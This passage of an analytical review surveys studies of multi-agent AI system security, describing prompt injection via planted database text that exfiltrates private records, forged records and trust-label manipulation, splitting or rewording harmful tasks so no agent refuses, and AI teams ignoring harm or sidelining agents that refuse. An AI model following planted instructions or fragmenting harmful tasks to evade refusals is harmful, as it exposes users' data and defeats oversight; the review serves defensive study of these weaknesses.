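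In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted the forged answer once in 180 questions when it searched the archive itself. It accepted the forgery 75 times when it had to rely on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read for it, and never when the reader was a second copy of Opus 5. The pattern was the same in Codex with a different forgery. GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors when it read alone, 44 when it relied on the weaker Terra, and 1 when it relied on another copy of Sol.

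Delegation alone was therefore not the problem. Opus 5 mentioned the missing reference line every time it read the forgery, but Haiku's reports mentioned it only 96 times out of 180. The orchestrator was also partly at fault, since it accepted the forged answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report mentioned the missing line.

These results have limits. The forged records led to wrong answers but did not get malicious code to run, and the models resisted explicit planted instructions in every test. Wang and Mannby also chose forgeries with clues that a careful reader could catch. When they removed both clues from one forgery, Opus 5 working alone accepted it 175 times out of 180, and delegation made no real difference. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a single search.

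A fixed order would not have helped much. In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby arranged the agents in a chain, where a misled worker reported to a final agent that never saw the source. The final agent repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. Five different models played the final agent, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The errors disappeared when the final agent also received the original record, which a designer can provide in a chain or a star.

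*The Capability Paradox* (2026) suggests that using the best model for every worker can make a managing agent more vulnerable to attack. In 42,000 trials, harmful requests hidden in plausible professional stories reached a managing agent through its workers' reports. As the workers became more capable, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9%.

The two findings may be compatible. A strong worker can catch visible flaws in a forged record, but a coherent story has no such flaws, and a stronger worker may retell it more convincingly. If so, replacing a weak worker with a strong one protects the orchestrator against some planted content but makes it more vulnerable to the rest.

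### A leak that passes every permission check

Many companies would worry more about a hijack exposing their data than about it executing code. They usually protect private records with access control, which means the database returns them only to users who are entitled to see them. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found a way around access control that doesn't require a flaw in the database.

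The system has an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission. An attacker without permission can't get the numbers by asking, however the request is worded, so the attacker plants instructions in the public table and waits for a user who has permission.

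Later, a manager with full access asks something harmless, such as which department an employee works in. The database agent reads the public table, finds the planted text and fetches the social security numbers, which it can now do because the manager has access to them. It includes the numbers in its report, along with a statement that they must be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator tells the email agent to send them there, and every component has had permission for the queries and messages it made.

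This attack has to mislead both the database agent and the orchestrator, so one might expect it to be rare. For some models it was. Naik and colleagues measured the average number of ordinary user queries before a leak. They also ran a version without the email agent, in which the attacker's aim was to copy the private data into the public table. This let them compare the database agent alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. The ranges below cover three sizes of database, with an attacker who does not know how the database is laid out:

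| Model | Emailed out through an orchestrator | Copied by the database agent alone | Copied with an orchestrator added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7–9 | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–20 | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34–56 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | No leaks | 250, or no leaks | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | 78–500 |

The last two columns are about as direct a test of adding an orchestrator as anyone has published, because the database agent and the attacker's goal stay the same. Leaks became roughly three to five times as frequent with GPT-4.1, became more frequent with GPT-4.1 mini, and appeared for the first time with Claude Sonnet 4. They became somewhat less frequent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With o4-mini, leaks were so rare in both versions that the numbers depend on one or two of them.

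So the orchestrator made things worse for three of the five models, even though it gave the system no new access. One possible explanation is that a database agent working alone reports to a person, who is unlikely to follow strange instructions in the report, but an orchestrator may turn those instructions into a new order and send it back to the database agent.

Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data but sometimes copied it. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular. A model's record against one kind of leak may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles another.

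They also combined strong and weak models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the workers, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once in 84 queries, and in most set-ups not at all. As workers, the GPT-4.1 mini agents had paraphrased the planted instructions so that their purpose was no longer obvious, and the stronger orchestrator had nothing suspicious to notice. This agrees with what Wang and Mannby found on much newer models.

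Naik and colleagues calculate that even a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days if each employee makes one query per day. However, the planted text often led to an incorrect answer to the manager's question. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without an attack but only 62% to 78% with one, so an observant user might realise that something was wrong.

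All five models date from 2025, so current ones may leak at different rates. Changing the model would not change the route, though. The data got out because a report from the database agent could trigger an email to a stranger, and a workflow with no connection between the database agent and the email agent would not have sent it.

### Which worker the orchestrator believes

Hijacking and data leaks depend on what a worker's report contains. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* also tested the label shown beside the report, such as the name of the model behind the worker. In each task, one of four workers has a risky goal and the other three try to help the user. The attacker can alter what one worker reads or how the system labels that worker, but cannot tamper with the orchestrator.

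The strongest effect came from labels indicating whether a worker belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The effect on actions was smaller. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paired examples printed in the paper, the models behind the labels also change, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

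The rates varied a good deal by model. The table shows how often each orchestrator still acted on the risky response after another worker had contradicted it, and how much harm remained at the end (higher is worse). All eight orchestrators ran in OpenCode, one of three programs the study used to connect the agents.

| Orchestrator | Acted on the contradicted response | Final harm score |
|---|---|---|
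| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 27.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76.0% | 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 17.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 77.7% | 17.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 34.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 13.6 |

The percentages cover only the runs in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator, which were a minority. When the orchestrator did not have to consult a minimum number of workers, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. Across all 16 systems, the risky worker stayed in charge after a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 runs. This may help explain why the two Kimi models had the highest percentages but the lowest harm scores.

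Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four workers had limited benefit. When at least one worker recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The timing of corrections mattered more. The risk went on to spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards.

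In tests with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator, proving that each label was genuine increased the final harm score in all three programs, presumably because verification makes a label look more trustworthy without making the response behind it safer. Hiding the labels worked better and improved 20 of 24 measurements, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs.

Unlike the fixed-turn experiment, this study identifies a weakness that comes from choosing workers at run time. In a fixed workflow, the programmer has already decided which worker does what, so an attacker gains nothing by relabelling one of them. An agent in a mesh that picks its own helpers would have the same weakness as an orchestrator.

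### A check in the wrong place

Trail of Bits gives no success rates for its demonstrations, but they show where a defence can fail. The firm built small systems with Google's Agent Development Kit and hijacked them in several ways. In the simplest, a malicious page causes the web agent to hand work directly to the code agent. The kit lets agents transfer tasks to one another, so including an orchestrator does not guarantee that every task passes through it.

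In one demonstration, the web agent has a security check in which a model examines text from web pages for signs of an attack. The attacker gets past it by putting the instructions in the web address that the user pastes into the request, because the check covers only page content. In another demonstration, a page plants a false user preference in the web agent's memory. Nothing harmful happens until the user later visits a different page, and by then the cause is hard to trace.

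Trail of Bits concludes that security checks belong in the layer that passes work between agents, where ordinary code should run them. A check inside one agent covers only the material its designer expected that agent to receive, and an attacker can deceive the agent about the result. In the office assistant, the software could record the source of each piece of text and refuse to send the code runner anything from a web page. That rule would apply whether the text arrived through the web reader, a pasted address or a stored preference, and would not depend on the orchestrator recognising an attack.

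## How dividing a task among agents hides a harmful request

Keeping web text away from the code runner does not protect against an employee who types a harmful request directly into the office assistant. The main defence is then for a model to recognise the harm and refuse. Suppose the employee asks for colleagues' home addresses to be sent to a private account. A single agent would read the whole request and might well refuse. An orchestrator might split it into three jobs: the records agent queries the staff table, the code runner puts the results into a spreadsheet, and the mailbox agent sends an attachment. Each agent sees only its own job, which is the kind of work it does every day.

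When a harmful request is divided among agents, the failure is that no agent refuses. The orchestrator is doing what the user wants, unlike in control-flow hijacking, where an outsider tricks it into working against the user.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) described an early version of the problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A weaker model produced harmless tasks related to a malicious one, a stronger model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions to complete the malicious task. The combination succeeded more often than either model alone. The attacker there had to arrange the division, whereas an orchestrator divides tasks for any user.

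### One executor or several specialists

Hagag and colleagues tested 13 system designs on the same harmful tasks, taken from three existing collections: 100 browser tasks, such as phishing and fraud; 160 coding tasks that asked for malware; and 44 desktop tasks. Seven of the designs divided the roles in different ways, two used other layouts, and four varied what agents could see of past work. They ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and parts of it with five other models. The agents had no safety instructions, so every refusal came from the model's training.

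In one browser task, the user wanted an email that impersonated a vendor to get confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. As an orchestrator with four specialists, it had the email sent in four steps: filling in the recipient, the subject, and the body, then clicking the send button. Each specialist started with only the orchestrator's instruction in its conversation. The specialist that filled in the body saw the deceptive text, but that text would look like ordinary business mail to anyone who didn't know the sender was an impostor.

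Each run had one of four outcomes. The system could refuse at the planning stage, a worker could refuse after receiving its instructions, the system could take some harmful action without finishing, or it could complete the harmful task. These are GPT-4o's results on the browser tasks, in per cent, with its success rate on 42 harmless tasks in the last column:

| Design | Refused in planning | Worker refused | Partly carried out | Completed | Harmless tasks completed |
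|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 92.9 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, general plan | 94 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 83.3 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, detailed plan | 90 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 92.9 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, one action at a time | 82 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 92.9 |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 40 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 95.2 |
| Orchestrator, three specialists | 43 | 5 | 25 | 27 | 97.6 |
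| Orchestrator, four specialists | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 | 97.6 |

An orchestrator with one executor completed 5% of harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that planning in one place makes the harm easier to notice, but the difference is only five tasks and could be chance. With specialists, the rate rose to between 27% and 38%, an increase too large to be chance.

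They attribute the jump to fragmentation, meaning that each agent sees too little of the harm to react. This fits the workers, which almost never refused. It doesn't explain the behavior of the orchestrator, which saw the whole request in every design but refused 82% to 94% of the time with one executor and only 40% to 45% with specialists. Small steps alone can't explain the jump, because the design whose executor performed one action at a time also used small steps and had the lowest completion rate.

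So the agent that had lost no context changed more. Hagag and colleagues say that orchestrators divide tasks without checking whether the tasks are safe. Perhaps a model that must choose among several specialists treats the request as a scheduling problem, but the experiment can't confirm this.

The specialist designs were also slightly better than the single agent at harmless tasks. A company that chose its design by testing only harmless tasks would not have seen the risk, and might have picked one of the most dangerous options.

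### Why no layout was safest everywhere

Hagag and colleagues also arranged the same four specialists as a star, a chain and a mesh, of which only the star had an orchestrator. The table shows GPT-4o's completion rates in per cent:

| Layout | Harmful browser tasks | Harmless browser tasks | Harmful code tasks | Harmless code tasks | Harmful desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
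| Star | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 | 13.6 |

On browser tasks, the star was the least safe layout and the mesh the safest. Every agent in the mesh could see the goal, so each had a chance to refuse, and the system refused 78% of harmful requests during planning. The mesh also did worst on harmless tasks, but when its agents shared a full history of their work, it completed 97.6% of them and still only 8% of harmful ones. This suggests that its safety was not simply due to lower competence.

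On code tasks the chain was by far the worst. Its specialists designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program, in that order, as human engineers often do. Hagag and colleagues think this sequence made a malware request look like a legitimate specification by the time it reached the later stages. The chain refused only 8.1% of requests during planning, compared with 25.6% for the star.

The star did better on code than on browser tasks partly because its workers refused more. They stopped 31.9% of the harmful code tasks but only 2% of the browser tasks, probably because an instruction to write part of a malicious program reveals more than an instruction to click a button. This may also be why adding specialists had the opposite effect on code, where the completion rate fell from 25.6% with two specialists to 17.5% with four. Hagag and colleagues suggest the rate may also have fallen because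 several of the coding specialists had overlapping tools and could check one another. Even so, every multi-agent design did worse on code than the single agent.

The desktop results add little evidence. The gap between the star and the chain is three tasks out of 44, and GPT-4o completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have failed at some harmful ones because it lacked the ability.

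These results suggest that a fixed order of agents is not enough to make a system safe. The chain had no orchestrator to corrupt and no run-time choice of agent, but it completed more than twice as many malware tasks as the star. A chain could still stop the employee from emailing home addresses if it had no path from the staff table to outgoing mail. Restricting paths would help less against malware requests, because the harm is in the program itself, which has to pass from one stage to the next for the system to work.

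Missing context is not the whole problem, because sharing the full history among the agents did not reliably help. In the star, the completion rate for harmful requests barely changed on browser tasks (31% to 33%) and rose on code tasks (17.5% to 23.8%). Only in the mesh on code tasks did the rate fall steadily as the agents saw more, from 20.6% to 15.0%. More information gives an agent a better chance of noticing harm, but it also makes the agent better at the task.

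### Better-aligned models

The effect was much smaller in models with stronger safety training. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. On malware, GPT-5.4 never exceeded 1.2%. In two weaker models, using two specialists raised the completion rate on browser tasks, from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B.

When GPT-5.4 planned browser tasks in detail for a single executor, it refused only 61% of them in planning, compared with 93% when it worked alone. The system completed 3% of the tasks and took some harmful action in another 25% without finishing, so the completion rate alone understates the risk. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% alone and 15.9% with one executor, a difference of two tasks.

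With specialist workers, GPT-5.4's orchestrator refused 91% to 97% of the harmful browser tasks before any worker received an instruction. Hagag and colleagues conclude that well-aligned models can detect harmful intent from partial context. These figures only weakly support that conclusion, because the orchestrator did nearly all the refusing and had the full context.

### The same layout with different software

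*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, compares systems that share a layout but run on different software. It covers a single agent and five multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4o. Three of the five have an orchestrator, and in the other two the agents hand work to one another. They run on Magentic-One, LangGraph, OpenAI Agents or Swarm, which are tools for connecting agents. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each system fully completed. In the last column, the harmful part was an extra instruction added to an otherwise ordinary request.

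| System | Running harmful code | Harmful web tasks | Harmful tool use | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 81.5 |
| Magentic-One, orchestrator | 83.7 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 92.5 |
| LangGraph, orchestrator | 52.8 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 75.6 |
| OpenAI Agents, orchestrator | 69.8 | No result | 20.5 | 70.7 |
| Swarm, no orchestrator | 73.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 | 99.0 |
| LangGraph, no orchestrator | 24.5 | 17.6 | 27.6 | 84.0 |

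Arora and colleagues correctly conclude that systems with an orchestrator are not inherently safer than single agents, since three of the eleven results for such systems are worse than the single agent's. But the other eight are better, so the table is poor evidence that orchestrators usually make misuse easier. One of those eight contains an error, because the four outcomes for OpenAI Agents on harmful tool use add up to 113%. The completion rate of 20.5% appears to be too high, based on the paper's separate count of refusals.

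The choice of software mattered about as much as the layout. On harmful code, the three systems with an orchestrator ranged from 52.8% to 83.7%, and the single agent fell within that range.

Arora and colleagues attribute part of this to how much information the orchestrator gives its workers. Magentic-One's orchestrator gave single-step instructions, such as opening a page or clicking a button, while LangGraph's handed over a whole subtask. When a user asked both systems to create an online forum attacking an actor, Magentic-One's web worker did it step by step, while LangGraph's, which received the full task, refused.

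The totals support this explanation less clearly than the example does. Across the harmful web tasks, no agent objected in 66.4% of Magentic-One's runs and 30.4% of LangGraph's. Most of that gap came from the orchestrators, as LangGraph's stopped 52.4% of the tasks and Magentic-One's stopped only 3.1%. Of the tasks that got past the orchestrator, workers refused about a third in both systems. LangGraph's workers may have done slightly better than that implies, because their orchestrator had probably already removed the most obviously harmful tasks.

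Some harmful requests also got through after an agent had refused. When Magentic-One's planner refused to write a plan, the software had no rule for stopping, so it called the workers anyway. In other runs, a worker refused and the orchestrator gave the job to a different one. A developer can fix both problems with ordinary code that treats a refusal as final but still retries after a failed search or an unreadable file.

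### Rewording, planning and approval

A request may change in several ways as it passes through an orchestrator to a worker. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, using a planner that writes steps and an executor that carries them out. They wrote 30 harmful requests in two versions, one blunt and one that presented the same goal as routine work, for example by describing the deletion of a live database table as a migration.

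Let *c*₁ be the share of blunt requests that the executor complies with when it receives them directly, and *c*₂ the share for the reworded requests. Let *c*₃ be the share when a planner first turns the reworded requests into steps, and *c*₄ the share when the executor is also told that the planner has checked and approved the steps. The total effect is then

*c*₄ − *c*₁ = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*c*₃ − *c*₂) + (*c*₄ − *c*₃),

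where the three brackets measure rewording, planning and approval. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Executor | Rewording | Planning | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +21 | −23 | +2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8 | 0 | −17 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +14 | +4 | +11 | +30 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +14 | −9 | +16 | +21 |

Comparing only the start and the end would have shown no effect on GPT-4o-mini, because two large effects cancelled out. It would also have hidden how much compliance depends on which planner is paired with which executor. Gemini was the most cautious executor when it received blunt requests directly, complying with 8.9%. With reworded requests, it complied with 38.9% when Claude was the planner and 75.6% when Gemini was also the planner.

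With only 30 requests, none of the separate effects is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Liu and colleagues then added 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks and measured the effect of rewording again. Rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and these increases are statistically significant. It had no measurable effect on Claude.

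Rewording is therefore the best-supported of the three effects, but a single agent would face the same problem because the attacker wrote the reworded requests.

The evidence on planning is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini, the executor, complied with blunt requests only 6.3% of the time when a Claude planner refused them, but 78.6% of the time when the planner produced steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that a planner protects the system by refusing requests, not by rewriting them in a safer form. But the planner probably let through the milder requests, which the executor would have been more likely to accept anyway. The planner also refused only 8.9% of the reworded requests, so refusals can't account for most of the 23-point drop in the table. Some of its plans may have been vaguer than the original request or included warnings.

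Approval is the easiest of the three to change. When Liu and colleagues told the executor to evaluate the steps independently, compliance fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. A developer can make that change by editing one sentence, but the experiment doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the executor would then refuse.

The executors in this study only wrote answers and had no tools. A language model judged whether they had complied. Two other judge models gave compliance rates up to 28 percentage points lower, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

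### A plan that breaks a rule no step breaks

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader who doesn't know the company's rules. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants live customer account figures on board members' personal devices before a meeting. The orchestrator plans three steps: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside service that refreshes automatically. Each step is routine, but together they put personal data on an external platform without the approval company policy requires.

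Ahad and colleagues tested 14 requests of this kind, and 10 led to a plan that violated policy although two safety filters had passed every step. They express this with a fragmentation score. If *f*_c(*T*ᵢ) is the score that filter *c* gives to step *T*ᵢ, with higher meaning more suspicious, the score for a plan *P* is

FS(*P*) = 1 − maxᵢ max_c *f*_c(*T*ᵢ).

It equals 1 when no filter finds anything suspicious in any step. All 14 plans scored 1.

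The paper's proof does not support its claim that no improvement to a filter that checks steps one at a time could close this gap. The proof shows only that a plan gets through if each of its steps scores below the filter's threshold, which is true by definition. A better filter could give some steps higher scores. When a language model examined the same plans, it found a problem within a single step in all 14 cases. The claim that the steps passed six kinds of filter is also too strong, since one of the six flagged 16 of the 42 steps, although it also flagged many harmless ones.

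A language model that read each plan as a whole, together with the relevant policy, detected all 10 violations. But Ahad and colleagues counted a plan as a violation only if this check had flagged it, so the check could not have missed any. It is more informative that the check raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, and that a separate set of fixed rules that traced where data would go flagged 9 of the 10 violations and none of the harmless plans.

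The more capable of two orchestrators produced violations in 10 of the 14 cases, and the weaker one in 5. The weaker one wrote a plan in only 9 cases, so part of the difference comes from its failure to write plans. The study is small, and no agents carried out the plans.

These requests also make it hard to tell a malicious user from an honest one, because an employee who had never read the data policy could easily ask for the same thing. A model trained to recognise bad intentions would find none, so the system needs the policy's rule to catch the request.

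### The orchestrator or the division of work

Removing the orchestrator while still dividing the task can show whether the orchestrator causes the problem. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did this with 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. The attacker's software split each task into about six steps and gave them one at a time to a single agent, whose memory was wiped after each step. Earlier steps could affect later ones only through changes to files, databases and other services.

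Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the harmful tasks when given each task whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given it in pieces. Splitting the tasks raised the share of attacks that fully succeeded from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. Most of the remaining attacks failed because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers split a cyberattack into smaller tasks for Claude Code.

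The system tested had no orchestrator, so dividing a task can hide harm without one. Besides dividing the task, the attacker's software kept suspicious names and values apart from the actions that used them and hid some harmful operations inside ordinary-looking files. Given what Liu and colleagues found about rewording, this disguise probably explains part of the effect.

The study also limits what one can conclude from GPT-5.4's good results. Strong models often refuse when one copy reads the entire request, but they do much worse when no copy does. In a star, the orchestrator always reads the entire request, so the agent that divides it is also the one best placed to refuse it. If the orchestrator is a weak or careless model, the other agents still see only parts of the request, and the orchestrator can't be relied on to refuse it.

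An attacker can avoid even a careful orchestrator by splitting the task in advance and sending each piece as a separate request, possibly from different accounts. Changing how the agents are connected would not help, because every agent, like a worker given one step, would see only part of the task.

Dividing a task among agents can weaken a system's judgement even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026) gave single agents and teams 12 business tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.9 points lower than the single agent, or 2.3 points lower with refusals excluded. In a simulated consultancy, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped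 emailing them and finished the proposal. Changing which agents could contact one another made little difference to the scores.

Missing information is only part of the reason. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project manager divided the work of building software among eight programming agents. The software had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, on a budget too small to treat everyone who needed it. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than software built by a single agent. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the problem does not consistently grow or shrink as models improve.

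The agents in these teams checked the finished system less often than a single agent did. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The teams performed like single agents when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and gave one programmer the authority to fix any part of the system.

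## What a coordinating agent can protect

The repair that worked in those programming teams went through a coordinator, the project manager. Defenders of orchestrators say one can also refuse a harmful task because it sees the whole task, keep workers that read untrusted text separate from workers that act, and settle disagreements between workers. They add that an orchestrator gives auditors one record to read and operators one place to stop the system.

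### Refusing the whole task

In a star topology, the orchestrator reads the entire request before any worker receives a piece, so it is well placed to refuse a harmful one. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, systems with GPT-4o and a single executor completed at most 5% of harmful browser tasks.

But an orchestrator can see the whole task without taking responsibility for the result. In the teams Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the manager read the full assignment, including the safety goal, and was the only agent with a link to every programmer. On average, these teams still did worse on safety than a single agent.

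The researchers then varied the teams, and the table shows their estimates for the hospital task across the Claude models they tested. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught, and each gain is relative to the ordinary team. The last column shows the share of the gain that disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

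| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was the programmer who could fix any part of the system, and the document was the manager's written safety requirements. The document did not make the programmers more likely to test the system or notice harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why the safety lead and the document worked best together.

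Two other changes gave more of the safety work to the manager at the hub. In one, the manager reviewed every module, and in the other, programmers had to report any safety concern to the manager, which decided what to do. Neither reliably closed the gap. This may be partly because the manager could read the files but not edit them, so it could not repair a reported fault itself. That suggests that being at the centre matters less than being able to both see the whole system and change it.

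Agents that don't coordinate can have that power too. In a second set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Srinivasan and colleagues added an ethics lead that was outside the chain of delegation but had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, those teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

The size of these gains should be interpreted cautiously. All the models came from one developer, and the hospital task had no right answer, because catching 95% of the sepsis cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient and the budget was $1,000. A team could therefore raise its safety score by overspending. On another programming task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the lead and the document together brought most teams within a few points of a single agent, but the Claude Opus 4.6 team still scored eight points lower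 than the single agent.

### Keeping readers apart from actors

If the office assistant's web reader can reach the code runner only through the orchestrator, a planted instruction has to get past at least one more agent. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like strong support for this separation. It tested two existing attacks, one of which used deceptive pop-up windows. The attacks succeeded between 37% and 77% of the time against single agents, but never against three multi-agent systems, Magentic-One and the open-source frameworks LangManus and OWL.

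In LangManus, the pop-up fooled the agent that used the browser, but the instruction did not reach the agent that could delete files. However, the comparison probably makes the teams look safer than they are, because the two success rates seem to measure different things. A single agent failed if it clicked on the pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas a team failed only if it carried out a harmful action such as deleting a file.

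The separation was much less effective against an attack that Liang and colleagues designed around the system's layout. Their attacker first questioned the system through its ordinary interface to learn which agents it had and how they connected, then planted text that each agent on the route mistook for a routine subtask and passed along. The target agent could run commands and change files but communicated only with other agents. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%.

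They ran the attack on all three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, repeating each combination 50 times. These are the averages for each layout, calculated from the published results. A tree has several levels of coordinators, and a ring is a chain whose last agent passes its output back to the first.

| Layout | Carried out a harmless but irrelevant action | Carried out a harmful action |
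|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

The star layout did worst. Liang and colleagues think this is because a well-connected hub passes the planted text on with little loss, while longer or more tangled routes give agents more chances to reword it or filter it out. This suggests that a hub can't be relied on as a barrier. The chain's 49% isn't very reassuring either. All of these layouts had a path from the exposed agent to the privileged one.

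The attacker in this study has more access than the outsider who emails the office assistant, because strangers normally can't question a company's internal system. They could question a public chatbot, and an open-source application reveals its layout to anyone who reads the code. Knowing the layout made the attack much more effective. Without that knowledge, the attacker spread the planted text indiscriminately, and harmful actions with GPT-4o didn't exceed 8% in any layout. Keeping the layout secret would therefore help, but not for long if the agents describe it when asked. The attacker's reconstructions of the layout scored 0.94 out of 1 on average for accuracy.

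The attack also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios in two real applications, a research assistant and a financial trading system, with up to ten attempts to refine the planted text in each. In two of the three failures, the planted text was saved to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the input was mostly numbers, which left little room for instructions. Neither the missing path nor the narrow format that stopped the attack depends on a coordinator.

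A hub can still be a useful place for controls. Liang and colleagues built a defence that keeps a trust score for each agent and withdraws permissions from agents with low scores. On Magentic-One with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 55.0% to 4.1% in a star and from 46.0% to 6.2% in a chain, so the star was no longer the weaker of the two.

### Settling disagreements

Worker agents sometimes make different recommendations, and without a coordinator it may be unclear which one to follow. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), agents defend a company network by investigating suspicious traffic and requesting that the system block it. One recommendation might apply to the entire network, while others apply to one part of it, one user or one session. *PocketAgents* proposes a coordinator to reconcile these recommendations, since a block on the entire network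 can do far more damage than ending one session.

In one of Barbieri and colleagues' 18 trials, a single outside address carried both the company's own monitoring traffic and an attacker's commands, on different ports. An agent hunting for the attacker and an agent responsible for monitoring could reasonably disagree about whether to block the address. A coordinator that heard from both could block only the attacker's port. In the trial, one agent found that solution by itself. All 18 trials used only one agent at a time, so the coordinator remains a proposal.

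Better evidence comes from research on teams with an unreliable member. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, took six systems and made one agent in each introduce subtle mistakes. The tasks were programming, tricky arithmetic, translation and judging other models' answers. Performance fell by 5.5% in systems with a higher-level agent, 10.5% in systems where all agents communicated as equals, and 23.7% in chains. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the first group, 12.1% and 9.2% for two ways of introducing mistakes, but still ranks it as the most resilient.)

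Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that the higher-level agent can compare several answers to the same question. In one of the systems, for example, two agents debate and a third judges. This explanation supports duplicating work as much as it supports having a judge. In the office assistant, only the records agent can query the database, so if it reports the wrong purchase history, the orchestrator has no other answer to compare it with.

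The main tests also never made the judge faulty. In a smaller test with two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues corrupted either an agent that assigns work or one that carries it out, and measured the share of programming problems the system still solved:

| System | Faulty agent assigns work | Faulty agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| MetaGPT | 22.0% | 26.8% |

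The results suggest that a faulty coordinator does more damage, as expected, but the gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164. Neither system belonged to the group with a higher-level judge, so how much that group would lose with a bad judge is still unknown.

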